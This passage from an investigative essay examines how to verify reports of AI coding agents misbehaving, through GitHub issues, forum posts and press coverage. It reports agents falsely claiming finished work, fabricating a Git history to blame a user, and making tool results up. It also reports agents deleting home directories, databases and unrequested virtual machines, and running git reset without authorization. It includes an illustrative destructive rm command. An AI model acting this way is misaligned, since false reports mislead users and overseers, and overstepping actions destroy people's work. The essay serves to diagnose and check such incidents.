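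Occasionally an agent claims to have done something it can't do, so the claim is false whatever the log contains. In Claude Code issue 2374, the agent claimed it had skipped a step because it relied on "visual scanning", an ability Al Hasan and Biswas say it doesn't have.

Codex's abilities have changed since issue 6562, which was filed before Chen and colleagues stopped collecting issues in April 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Browser Use Developer Mode*, reports that version 26.609 of the Codex app, released on June 11, 2026, added controlled access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets programs inspect and control the browser. According to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI OpenAI released CDP support for browser use on Codex*, this access lets Codex read network traffic. In a newer session with developer mode turned on, Codex could perform the same four steps, and a reader would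 need the call record to judge the claim.

Access to a tool doesn't prove that the agent used it. Chen and colleagues describe a case from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The user had given an agent a web search tool, but the agent returned text that looked like search results without calling the tool (issue 3154).

### A promise to continue: Codex issue 10828

In issue 10828, the agent made a false claim about work it had not yet done. It wrote "I'm continuing now..., and will return results only once complete", but its turn had already ended and it did nothing more.

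An agent can say it is continuing a task and then stop, because the harness treats a message without a tool call, such as "I'm continuing now", as the final answer. According to Shi's *Codex source dive agentic loop*, the harness continues the task at that point only if further input from the user is waiting.

To judge such a report, a reader needs the entries that come after the promise:

- If a tool call follows in the same turn, the agent did continue.
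- If the turn ends normally and the next entry is the user asking what happened, the promise was false.
- If the message breaks off or an error follows, a lost connection or a fault in the harness may have stopped an agent that would otherwise have continued.

Chen and colleagues write that the turn "silently ended" while the model was generating its response. This wording doesn't quite rule out an interruption. A reader should also check whether the agent had left a command running in the background, because part of the promised work could then have been under way.

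A user proposed that Codex notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that the team could do little except improve the model through training. The developer has a point, because the harness can't easily distinguish a promise, a finished answer and a follow-up question, which are all messages without a tool call. But it can detect the end of a turn, so it could notify the user after every turn without interpreting the text. The agent might still leave the job unfinished, but the user would know to stop waiting.

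### An invented Git history: Claude Code issue 7268

In issue 7268, a user had told Claude Code to keep the existing architecture of a program's data collection code. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent rewrote it anyway and the new code crashed. The agent then explained the crash with a false Git commit history that shifted blame away from its own changes.

Git makes this kind of claim unusually easy to test. It computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, author, date and place in the history, so an invented identifier will almost certainly match nothing. A reader with the repository can run `git show` followed by the identifier. If Git finds no such commit, the agent probably made it up, though someone may have rewritten the history since. `git reflog`, which lists the recent positions of the local branches, can help rule that out.

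Models do invent such identifiers. In the Hacker News exchange about the five Claude Code sessions, bcherny listed the end of a commit identifier among the details the model had fabricated.

An outsider without the repository can look in the log for a `git log` call before the agent's explanation.

| What the log contains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No call that reads the history | The agent had no source for its account, unless the harness had supplied recent commits in the prompt |
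| A call whose output differs from the agent's account | The agent misreported what it had read |
| A call whose output matches | The commits exist, and any mistake lies in how the agent interpreted them |
| A `git commit` call that creates the commits in question | The agent changed the repository itself |

An agent can blame the wrong person even when the output matches. Git normally records the name configured on the computer as the author, so a commit made by the agent may carry the user's name. An agent that no longer has its own edits in context could read that history and conclude that the user broke the code. The attribution line that Claude Code adds to commits would help distinguish the agent's commits from the user's, unless the user turned it off.

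Al Hasan and Biswas write that the agent "hallucinated" the history, which suggests that it described false commits but didn't create any. That would be less serious than tampering with the repository, because the real history would still be intact.

The reporter also quotes the agent's later admission: "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." This is weak evidence, especially of a motive, as are other apologies from agents. The issue's title, which includes "Deception/Coverups", is the reporter's interpretation. Comparing the agent's account with the repository could show that the history was false, but not why the model wrote it.

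### When the agent may have reported correctly

A claim can also look false because of a fault elsewhere. Suppose an agent writes "I saved the results to `results.csv`", but the user finds no such file in the project folder. The complaint is reasonable, but the log may contain an innocent explanation.

The tool may have wrongly reported success. The log would then contain a call to write the file and a result confirming the write, which the agent would have passed on. Tools sometimes damage files. In Claude Code issue 13080, the tool for writing files reportedly corrupted some characters, such as those used to draw boxes. To test this explanation, a reader can find the result with the same identifier as the call. If that result is an error, the tool did not report success. If it confirms the write, the reader can repeat the call in the same version and compare the file with the text in the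 request.

The agent may have saved the file in a different folder. A bare name like `results.csv` refers to the tool's working folder, which Claude Code's log records on every line. If the path leads to the folder the user searched, this explanation fails. Otherwise the user should search the rest of the disk. In Claude Code issue 12364, for example, which Al Hasan and Biswas collected, the agent kept getting the path of the user's home directory wrong. In issue 975, also in their collection, it reportedly changed files in a separate repository and then denied having left its own directory.

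If the user saw the claim only on the screen, the fault may be in the display. The harness writes some status messages itself, and an interface may hide tool calls, so that a user thinks nothing ran. A reader can check where the claim came from by searching the log for the exact sentence. If it appears in one of the model's messages, it didn't come from the interface, but the harness is the more likely source if a complete log doesn't contain it.

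Compaction can create a false claim or make a true one look false. The compaction summary might turn "next, save the results" into "saved the results", and the agent would then repeat the summary's error. To check for this, the reader needs the text of the summary. If no compaction happened before the claim, or the summary doesn't describe the results as saved, the error didn't come from compaction. A true claim can look false if the agent saved the results before compaction and the reader checks only the calls made afterward. Searching the whole log for the write call addresses this possibility.

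Sometimes the agent requested the right action but never received a usable result. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026), a page on a user's site, lists Claude Code issue 63538, about a model that made up tool output after part of a batch of simultaneous calls was cancelled. In a case like this, a reader who looks only for the call would wrongly clear the agent. The log also has to contain a result for that call that supports the agent's claim.

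The model can also receive incomplete results. In *Opus 4.7 postmortem*, arknill reports 167,770 cases in which Claude Code cut tool results short. The figure comes from one user's measurements of their own traffic, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens to others. If a harness removed the line "1 failed" from a test report, the agent might claim success based on what remained. To rule this out, a reader would need to compare the command's full output with the result the harness sent to the model, but the session log may contain only one of the two.

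The details of a tool call matter as well. The forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes how Claude claimed to have "reread" a file. The log did contain calls to read it, but each call limited the number of lines. The limits over seven readings were 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and according to the post, Claude had skipped four-fifths of the file.

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding tools link an agent's claims to command records, diffs and checks of the system's state. For the partly read file, the link would have led to a real call, but the user would still have had to open it and notice the line limit.

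## Is an issue easier to verify than a social-media post?

People also report misbehaving agents on X, Reddit and company forums, often to a much larger audience than an issue gets. An issue is usually easier to check, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the text and many of the issue's readers use the same tool. But the strongest evidence is the record of the agent's tool calls, which some reporters include in their posts and many leave out of their issues.

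### What each medium keeps

| Property | GitHub issue | Post on X or Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | The maintainers can require answers, such as the version | The author decides what to include |
| Room for logs | About 65,000 characters of text, plus attached files | X gives non-paying users 280 characters and Reddit allows far more, but a full log usually needs a link to another site |
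| Edit history | Readers can open earlier versions of an issue or comment | X shows earlier versions of an edited post; Reddit marks a post as edited but doesn't show the old text |
| Stable address | The address works unless someone deletes the issue; an issue moved to another repository gets a new number there, but the old address redirects to it | The address works for as long as the post exists |
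| Bulk retrieval | A free interface returns issues with their dates, labels and state | X charges for most access, and Reddit limits it |
| Replies from people who can test the claim | Mostly users of the tool and its maintainers | Depends on the community |
| Maintainer's answer | Below the report, with a badge for the person's role and sometimes a link to a code change | Often in a separate post |
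| Deletion | Administrators of the repository can delete an issue; an outside reporter can't | The author can delete the post, and so can the platform or, on Reddit, the moderators |

GitHub's edit history is useful because reporters often learn more after they post. In Gemini CLI issue 4586, Gupta reported that his files were gone, then wrote in a follow-up that he had found them. If he had rewritten the original report instead, readers could still have opened the earlier text. On Reddit, they would have seen only that he had edited the post. However, the author of a GitHub issue, or anyone with write access to the repository, can erase the content of an old version, though the date of the edit and the editor's name stay visible.

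A social-media post can disappear even after the press has covered it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Reddit post from September 2026, now gone, in which a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files. The post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, many of them mocking the developer for having no remote backup.

Readers can still partly check TechRadar's summary. The agent was clearing out a test environment that contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another location), and it followed them into the developer's live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The difference, roughly 48,250, is close to the 48,218 live files the developer reported losing. The cause also resembles the one in Claude Code issue 36339. But readers can no longer search the original post for a command, a version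 number or a later correction.

An issue has a different weakness because the company under criticism usually runs the tracker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each delete issues from their own repositories. A deleted issue leaves a gap in the numbering, but outsiders can't tell from the gap what the issue contained. The companies can't delete a critic's post on X, although a critic who regrets a report can remove it more easily there than on GitHub. Saving a copy in a web archive helps guard against both kinds of deletion.

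Replies are most valuable when other users can reproduce the fault. Notebookcheck covered GitHub reports that Codex was wearing out users' drives with logging that made tens of thousands of database insertions and deletions per minute. Any Codex user can measure this on their own computer. A single deletion on a stranger's computer is much harder to reproduce, whichever site the report is on. The community also matters more than the type of site, since readers on Hacker News were the ones who tested the commands in issue 4586.

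### July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and the HOME variable

In July 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, and within days several developers wrote on X that the largest one, Sol, had deleted their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three of them. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't asked for. Joey Kudish reported that Sol had deleted files it shouldn't have touched. The passages the press quoted from these posts describe the damage but include no command, version number or log.

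The posts got an answer quickly. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, replied on X, and Willison (2026) reproduced the reply on July 16. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", Sottiaux wrote, and had found that the deletions most commonly happened under these conditions:

- The user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto-review.
- The model tried to change the HOME variable so that it pointed to a temporary directory.
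- The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Auto-review was a fairly new feature. Codex users previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

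HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs look for their settings. An agent might change it for a good reason, such as keeping a test from touching the user's real settings. The following invented command shows how this can go wrong:

`HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests; rm -rf "$HOME"`

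The first half gives HOME a temporary value, but only for the test program. In the second half, `$HOME` still refers to the user's real home directory, and `rm` deletes it. Anyone can confirm this safely by replacing the second half with `echo "$HOME"`, which prints the real path. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include a command, so the model may have made the mistake differently. For instance, it might have changed HOME in one tool call and deleted `$HOME` in a later one, after the harness had started a new shell with the original value.

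This explanation fits Shumer's loss well, because most of a Mac user's files are in the home directory. It fits Lemos's much less well, because production databases usually run on a server, and tests that write to the wrong database can destroy its contents without touching anyone's home directory. Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", so he didn't claim to have explained every case. But a single statement on X answered several complaints, and readers could easily take it to cover all of them. If each developer had filed an issue, OpenAI would have had to answer, merge or ignore each one, and outsiders could have seen which it did.

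Some details also changed as news sites repeated the explanation. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed "most commonly" to "almost always", and its opening says that the model clears the HOME variable. Clearing a variable deletes no files; the damage comes from deleting the folder it refers to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls HOME a temporary directory variable, although it normally points to a permanent folder. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) refers to incidents that "affected users globally", which sounds much bigger than a handful of reports. Readers can correct the first two errors because Willison copied Sottiaux's words exactly.

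### What a Codex issue would have added

Neither Techzine nor The Decoder mentions a Codex issue about the July deletions, but a later issue suggests what one might have contained. In issue 59060, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger gives the Codex CLI version (0.166.0), subscription (Business), model (`gpt-6-sol medium`) and platform (`Linux 6.17.0-1017-aws x86_64`). The "aws" marks a version of Linux for Amazon's cloud servers, which slightly supports the user's statement that the agent was working on a server. The issue form offers no similar way to check the title's claim that the incident cost more than $10,000.

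However, the form that OpenAI used in April 2026 had no box for the permission mode or for logs, so it would have missed the most important facts about the July deletions. Sottiaux's post on X about the deletions was more informative than a typical completed form would have been, but harder to check because he published no logs.

Vaughan goes further than Sottiaux and states that every reported deletion happened in full access mode with no sandbox. That may be true of the reports he collected, but it is weak evidence of who was at fault for the deletions. In the comments under Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), a reader called Bahbus wrote that full access is off and auto-review is on by default, and that Shumer must have changed both settings. Bahbus had no access to Shumer's settings. A log or `/status` output from the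 session would have been better evidence.

A later account of the fix also weakens Bahbus's argument. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* states that OpenAI closed off a way users could enter full access mode unintentionally. If so, some of the affected users may never have chosen that mode. The article is second-hand, based on reporting by The Decoder, and doesn't identify any user to whom this happened.

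Another exchange in the same comments shows how much a short post can omit. A reader called ColaMan wrote that Claude had put a word in backticks in a commit message and the shell had tried to run it as a command. Gemini CLI issue 3037 explains the same kind of fault, which makes the comment believable, but ColaMan gave no version or operating system. When another reader criticized the setup, ColaMan admitted leaving out information to see whether anyone would take the bait, and explained that the agent had been working with a copy that was easy to replace. Reporters can leave out context on GitHub too, but a maintainer is likely to ask for it.

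### The evidence that OpenAI already had

OpenAI warned of this kind of behavior in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document about the models' safety tests published on July 9, before the posts appeared. For one test, OpenAI took the opening parts of coding sessions by its own staff and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same point. A third model simulated the results of their tool calls so that the agents couldn't do real damage. An automated monitor rated the outcome from 0 to 4.

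Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, although both rates were low. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI also describes a case from its own offices. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find machines with the names it was given, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed folders of work in progress. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work might have been lost.

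OpenAI cautions that these results don't directly measure safety outside the company, because its staff use the model differently from other people. The results come from the vendor and concern the same model, which makes the July posts more plausible, but they can't confirm what happened on Shumer's Mac.

The same document contains a possible clue about the cause. In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5, though the two were level when the test also counted whether they finished the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautious instructions to prevent overwriting, but relied on training for GPT-5.6. After the deletions, the first measure Sottiaux announced was a change to the developer message, which is part of the prompt. OpenAI may have concluded that training alone wasn't enough, although the overwriting test didn't cover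 the mistake with HOME.

Sottiaux also announced more guidance toward safer permission modes, more safeguards in the harness, and a detailed post-mortem within days. According to Renascence, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief summary on a small site called Daily News, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME and gave the models further safety training.

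Outsiders can check part of this because Codex CLI's code is public. If the harness examines deletion targets, the check should be in the code, along with the date OpenAI added it. A reader could also test whether it catches `rm -rf "$HOME"` after a failed attempt to change the variable. Outsiders can't inspect the training in a comparable way.

Renascence also writes that the model triggered a cleanup routine meant for temporary directories. Sottiaux's account mentions no such routine, and a command the model wrote itself would explain the deletions equally well. The public code would also help settle this.

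### December 2025: a Reddit report with the command

In December 2025 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted the home directory on their Mac. The report resembles Claude Code issue 10077, filed two months earlier by a user of Ubuntu Linux. The Reddit report has better evidence on the most important point. Secondary accounts of issue 10077 disagree about the command that caused the loss, whereas the Mac user had a log that contained it. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Claude read the log and found this command:

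`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three targets look like folders inside a project, and the fourth is the user's home directory. If the log is genuine, it shows that the deletion began in the home directory rather than at the root of the disk, and that the model itself wrote the tilde. Both points remain open for issue 10077.

The passage is still a model's description of a log, and it includes an interpretation. Claude wrote that the agent had "accidentally" included the home directory, but a log can't show whether something was an accident. A reader who has the log can ignore that word and look up the command, so the passage is much stronger evidence than an agent's account of its own conduct that can't be checked.

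The mistake may have come from a folder literally named `~`, like the one in Claude Code issue 12637. If the project contained such a folder, the agent might have seen it listed next to `tests`, `patches` and `plan` and copied the name into the command. Anyone with the log could check this hypothesis by looking for an earlier tool call that listed the folder.

The report spread from Reddit to Hacker News, where tamnd's post, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, linked to it and received 255 points. A reader there, ashishb, described a tool that runs agents in a container, an isolated environment that contains only the current folder. That is good advice for other users, but it doesn't help establish what happened on the Mac.

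Issue 10077 has two advantages over the Reddit report, though neither makes up for a missing command. Anyone can search for its labels, and readers can use its number to compare secondary accounts, such as Docker's and Yurukusa's, with the original.

### How reports reach the people who can investigate

Publicity can get a company's attention when an ordinary complaint might not. Shumer's and Lemos's posts led to press coverage and a public explanation, which Willison published only a week after OpenAI released the system card. The response may have been this fast partly because Shumer runs an AI company and has a large audience. Most users couldn't count on the same response.

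Even a company that responds quickly needs data from the session. OpenAI found during its earlier investigation of Codex that reports sent through `/feedback` let engineers trace individual conversations through its systems and identify the exact hardware that handled them. A company gets no such data from a post on X unless it contacts the author, whereas an issue can include the identifier of an uploaded session.

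Staff on company forums sometimes send users to another channel for this reason. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a thread on Google's forum, Saw_Moe reported losing a week's work in Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The evidence was a confession in which the agent attributed the loss to a deletion command that had been running for more than 16 minutes. The command as quoted, `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, doesn't name a folder, so readers can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong one or the software garbled its name. A staff member apologized, said Google's internal teams were looking into the case, and recommended filing a bug report through Antigravity's "Report Issue" option.

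That option may give engineers better data, but it isn't a public tracker, so using this official channel doesn't make a report easier for the public to verify. If Saw_Moe followed the advice, outsiders could still read only the forum post, and any diagnosis went into Google's private records.

### The medium and the reporter

Imagining the same person submitting the same text to both an issue tracker and social media can separate the effects of the medium from those of the reporter. If Shumer had copied his post into the Codex tracker, GitHub would have rejected it until he filled in the required boxes, including the version and the steps to reproduce. Later readers could have seen any edits, and researchers could have collected the report along with thousands of others, but OpenAI could also have deleted it.

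The command, the prompt, the log and any mention of full access mode would have been missing in both places unless he chose to add them. An issue form can encourage reporters to include such details, but it can't ensure that the details are accurate.

Careful reporters often supply these details without a form. On March 7, 2026, a user wrote on OpenAI's forum that files had disappeared from a project, the desktop and other folders on a Windows 11 computer. The post, which *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) reproduces on another site, gives the approximate time, the app, the model (GPT-5.4) and the mode (full access). It includes a detail that was missing from the official form a month later. It also indicates that users were reporting large deletions in full access mode before GPT-5.6 existed, although the cause may have been different.

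A later reply in the same forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, has better evidence than many issues. Its author reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on September 22, 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app on a Mac. According to the author, the session log shows that Codex wasn't in full access mode and that its sandbox allowed it to write only in `~/Documents/Codex`. The log contains no command to move or delete the Documents folder, and the only deletion in it is of a temporary file inside the project.

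The author also found that the Mac's Trash had changed at 17:38:12 that day. The `rm` command deletes files without putting them in the Trash, so if the missing files went through the Trash, the cause was probably something other than the agent running `rm`, such as the app's own code, another program or a person. The report is second-hand and a log can be incomplete, but the author gave investigators a time, a folder and a likely explanation to rule out, without using an issue form.

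## When has a detailed report been wrong or misleading?

A user can report accurate times, version numbers and test results and still blame the wrong program. This happened in March 2026, when johnmathews reported in Claude Code issue 40710 that the tool was silently wiping out uncommitted work every ten minutes.

### The repeated reset: Claude Code issue 40710

According to the issue, Claude Code 2.1.87 ran two Git operations in the user's project folder on a fixed schedule. The first, `git fetch origin`, downloads the latest commits from the server. The second, `git reset --hard origin/main`, makes the tracked files match the server's main branch and discards any uncommitted changes. *Claude Code Bug Report* (AIToolly, 2026) and *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) summarize the evidence.

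| Evidence | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95 resets in Git's reflog, at exact ten-minute intervals | A timer triggered the resets | Which program ran the timer |
| A test change to a tracked file disappeared at the next reset | The resets destroyed work | Which program reset the file |
| `fswatch`, which reports changes to files, recorded new lock files inside `.git` at the reset times | Some program was updating Git's records | Which program, since `fswatch` reports only the files |
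| A monitor that checked every 0.1 seconds found no `git` process | No sample caught a Git command | Whether a command ran between samples |
| Claude Code's compiled program contains functions that fetch from the server | Claude Code can fetch | Whether it did so at those times |

The timing is good evidence of an automatic process, but any program with access to the folder could have produced it. A Cursor staff member was more cautious with a similar clue in *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*. A user's log showed part of the editor restarting about every five minutes, which matched the timing of the unwanted rewrites. The staff member treated this as a lead and wrote that the log didn't establish the cause.

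The claim that Claude Code caused the resets therefore depended heavily on the process monitor. If no `git` process was running during a reset, some program must have used its own Git code, and Claude Code was the obvious candidate.

mthwsjc_ (2026) posted the report to Hacker News on the day it was filed, under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. About two hours later, kccqzy objected that a Git command can start and finish between two of the monitor's samples. If a reset takes 0.02 seconds, a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has a 20% chance of catching it and about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing five in a row. The chance of missing 95 in a row is practically zero, so the value of this evidence depends on how many resets happened while the user was monitoring.

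The objection is weaker for the fetch, which has to wait for a server and usually takes longer than 0.1 seconds. If a `git` process was making the fetches, a working monitor should have caught some of them. kccqzy suggested replacing `git` with a small script that records every call and then runs the real program. This would catch even very short calls, but not calls from a program that bypasses the script.

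Just over an hour later, another reader, Jarred, wrote that he had investigated and that Claude Code has no code that runs this reset. He thought the user had probably used the `/loop` command to repeat a prompt every ten minutes, or had asked Claude to schedule the job.

The reporter then updated the issue to say that the cause was "a bug in a tool I built", which was running on the same computer for testing. The tool's configuration pointed at the project folder, and each time the tool checked the server for changes, it reset the folder to match. Zhang adds in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the tool used GitPython, a library for controlling Git from Python.

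This explanation rests on the reporter's word, but it is convincing. The reporter had no reason to take the blame falsely, and a tool that checks a server on a schedule explains both the exact timing and why Hacker News readers found no resets when they checked their own projects. Jarred was right that the fault wasn't in Claude Code, but he guessed the cause wrong.

GitPython normally works by starting the `git` program. If the reporter's tool used it that way, `git` processes did run and the monitor did not detect them.

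The issue also had the label "has repro", which could be misread as confirmation. The reporter could reproduce the loss because their own tool was still running each time they tried. Repeating a test on one computer doesn't show which of two programs caused the loss if both are running every time.

### How the wrong diagnosis spread

Bob called the evidence "thorough" the day after the report appeared, then discussed whether Anthropic had chosen this design deliberately. Bob also advised users to commit everything immediately because committed changes would survive. This is only partly true, because resetting to `origin/main` also moves the branch, so unpushed commits disappear from it, although the reflog can usually recover them. AIToolly describes the bug as confirmed and doesn't mention the reporter's correction.

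In *Claude Code just git reset --hard my repo*, Austin cites issue 40710 and writes "It happened to me too". Austin reports losing two hours of work but gives no log, date or version. The post also promotes a cheaper service for accessing Claude.

Austin may have lost work, but the fault in issue 40710 wasn't the cause unless the reporter's private tool was also running on Austin's computer. Austin's explanation, that Claude resets a repository when it tries to "fix" uncommitted changes, doesn't match that fault either, because such resets would happen at irregular times. The proposed remedy, a rule in Claude Code's settings that denies `git reset`, could stop a reset that Claude requests, but it wouldn't have helped in the original case because the reporter's tool didn't ask Claude Code for permission.

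The story was easy to believe because Claude Code users had reported real resets before. According to Zhang, in issue 7232 Claude assured the user that `git reset --hard` was safe and ran it without authorization, destroying hours of work. Anthropic has since made auto mode block the command unless the user asked to discard local changes. These earlier cases make it plausible that Claude will sometimes request a reset, but they aren't evidence of a timer inside Claude Code.

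### Reports that an agent may have written

Another Hacker News reader, wswope, suspected that Claude Code had failed to find the cause and then offered to write the bug report. A different reader said Claude Code had made them the same offer after getting confused about their shell environment. wswope's explanation is plausible for issue 40710, but nobody in the discussion proved it.

Someone or something may have filled in part of the form without checking, because the system versions don't match. AIToolly lists macOS 15.4 with Darwin 25.3.0, but macOS 15 uses Darwin 24, and Darwin 25 belongs to macOS 26. The mistake could have come from the report or from AIToolly's summary, and it isn't evidence about who reset the files.

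A user who asks Claude Code "why do you keep resetting my repository?" is asking it to investigate itself and has already assumed that it is responsible. The agent may then look only for ways in which Claude Code could have done it. It can quickly produce a dozen technical findings, and a reader may mistake their number for a thorough search. A Hacker News reader noticed that the reporter had apparently not tried turning Claude Code off for ten minutes to see whether the resets continued.

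Errors can also build up when agents read each other's work. Bob describes running "autonomous sessions every 30 minutes", so an agent may have written the post. If so, its approval of the evidence adds little, because an agent can summarize an issue without testing any of it.

Liu and colleagues found that an agent's help in writing a report had no measurable effect on the report's validity, so that help alone is not a reason to reject it. Models can also diagnose difficult faults if they have the right material. After Anthropic traced the bug in idle Claude Code sessions, it gave two models the faulty code changes and the repositories needed for full context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. An agent on a user's computer normally has only Claude Code's compiled program, which is much harder to interpret than source code.

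### Asking the agent why it acted

After a failure, many users ask the agent for its reasons and paste the answer into their report. In the frontpage discussion of Gupta's lost files, chowells argued that asking is pointless because the model can only play the part of a person answering the question. gpm replied that the model receives the session's history again with the new question. The model can search a long history faster than the user can, and may find, for example, that a command failed.

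Both are right about different parts of the answer. A model can quote a command from the history, but it has no separate record of why it requested the command, so any reason that isn't in the text is a guess. A third reader, nullc, suggested testing this by giving a model an invented history and asking why it did those things. According to nullc, the model will make up reasons for actions it never took.

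A small example in the same discussion mixes the two parts. Claude deleted the files in a database folder and rewrote them, although the user's to-do list marked that task as complete. When the user, dkersten, asked why, Claude answered roughly that it thought it was supposed to do the task, saw files in the directory and so deleted them. A reader with the log could check whether Claude listed the folder before the deletion, but couldn't use it to confirm what Claude "thought".

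Willison quotes Claude's diagnosis of the December 2025 Mac deletion, which at least included a command that readers could look up. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum about a wiped `C:` drive, quotes an agent that "feels useless" and blames "a code error", but the quoted apology doesn't identify the error. Saw_Moe quotes a confession in which the agent gave two different explanations. It wrote that it had accidentally run a command, which would mean it chose the wrong one, and also that the command "went rogue", which would mean something went wrong while the command was running.

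### A folder named after a competitor

Another post on Google's forum, *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, alleges that Gemini CLI deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission. The poster finds it suspicious that the folder's name included a competitor's product. The post mentions screenshots but includes no command, version or log.

One forum post about a deletion is probably a retelling of the July 2025 case in Gemini CLI issue 4586. The folder name in the post differs only in its first letter from `claude-code-experiments`, the name LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* gives in its account of that case. When another forum user asked for logs, the poster admitted not owning the machine where the deletion happened. A second user could have chosen almost the same folder name, but nothing in the post indicates a separate event, so it shouldn't count as a second case.

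If the post retells Gupta's case, it leaves out that he had told Gemini to work on that folder and that the files later turned up. According to Slashdot, the folder held his Claude coding experiments. The AI Incident Database links to the issue, where readers can check the request in the attached transcript.

The poster's other evidence comes from a conversation on a different computer. When asked whether it "hates Claude", Gemini denied any rivalry and then explained the supposed bug using the example path `target_dir/claude`. The question had just introduced the word "Claude", which is enough to explain the path, though the poster treats it as a sign of rivalry. Unless the user supplied a record of the original session, Gemini also had no information about the deletion beyond what the user had told it. Neither its denial nor its example can show why another session deleted a folder.

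Even proof that Gemini CLI deleted a folder named after Claude would not show that it did so because of the name. People who try several coding agents often have folders named after those agents, and they are more likely to post about a deletion that looks like sabotage. If Gemini CLI wrongly deleted 1,000 folders at random, and 2% of them had "claude" in their names, about 20 users would have a deletion that looked like sabotage even though the names played no part.

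The poster also claims that Gemini CLI has deleted more than 30,000 lines of production code. If true, this weakens the accusation, because it suggests the tool can destroy work even when no rival's name is involved.

A researcher could easily test whether the folder's name mattered by creating identical folders called `claude-experiments`, `gemini-experiments` and `blue-experiments`, giving the same version of Gemini CLI the same task in each, and repeating this many times. A much higher rate of deletion for `claude-experiments` would show that the name affected the outcome. It wouldn't show hostility, since the name might make the folder look like leftovers from another tool.

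### Other programs and forgotten settings

Several programs can together damage a repository even when each does something ordinary. In *claude code ate my repo*, a user describes ten Claude Code sessions that shared one Git index, the file that lists what goes into the next commit. Something corrupted the index between 03:29 and 03:33. According to the user, a later `git add` created a new index containing a single file. A commit made from that index would record all the other files as deleted. The user also had a system that committed changes automatically, so no agent needed to decide to delete anything.

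The user suspects that one session briefly removed the index while another was reading it. But the user also notes that Git replaces the index through an atomic rename, so other programs should find either the old file or the new one. Something else may have removed it.

A report that blames Git can also be wrong about what is lost. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that the editor's checkpoints, its own saved states, don't use either command. If `git stash` did run, it would have saved the changes to tracked files before removing those changes from the folder, and `git stash list` might still show them.

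Reporters also make mistakes about settings, because they describe the protections they remember. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a Cursor user asked only for the right syntax and lost hours of work. The user later found that auto-run was on and that a box in which they had once written something like "Do not run destructive commands" had disappeared from the settings. The agent still did more than the user asked, but if the user hadn't checked the settings, they might have accused it of ignoring an instruction that Cursor may no longer have been sending.

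### Checks that catch these errors

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| Another program did it | Quit the agent and see whether the fault continues; record which process changes the files |
| An agent drafted the report | Run its main tests again by hand, and list the explanations it didn't test |
| The diagnosis comes from the agent's own explanation | Find the tool call it refers to, and leave out any reason that the log can't support |
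| The reporter forgot a setting | Copy the current permission rules, hooks and scheduled jobs into the report |
| The story is a repeat | Ask for the date, version and log of the new event, and search older issues for the same command or folder name |
| The reporter inferred a motive | Repeat the task with a neutral name |

A good way to rule out a suspected cause is to check records that it would have changed. *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects*, a report about Cursor, ruled out a Git operation because the reflog and the index hadn't changed. Cursor's staff accepted the diagnosis and called the fault a likely bug on their side.

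The quickest test for issue 40710 would have been to save a copy of the project, quit every Claude Code process, change a tracked file and wait twenty minutes. The reporter's tool would still have reset the file, showing that Claude Code didn't need to be running. That result would not have ruled out a scheduled job that Claude had created earlier and that kept running without it. On a Mac, `crontab -l` lists one common kind of scheduled job, and `fs_usage` shows which process is accessing a file, which the `fswatch` record lacked.

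## What happens to a report after it is filed?

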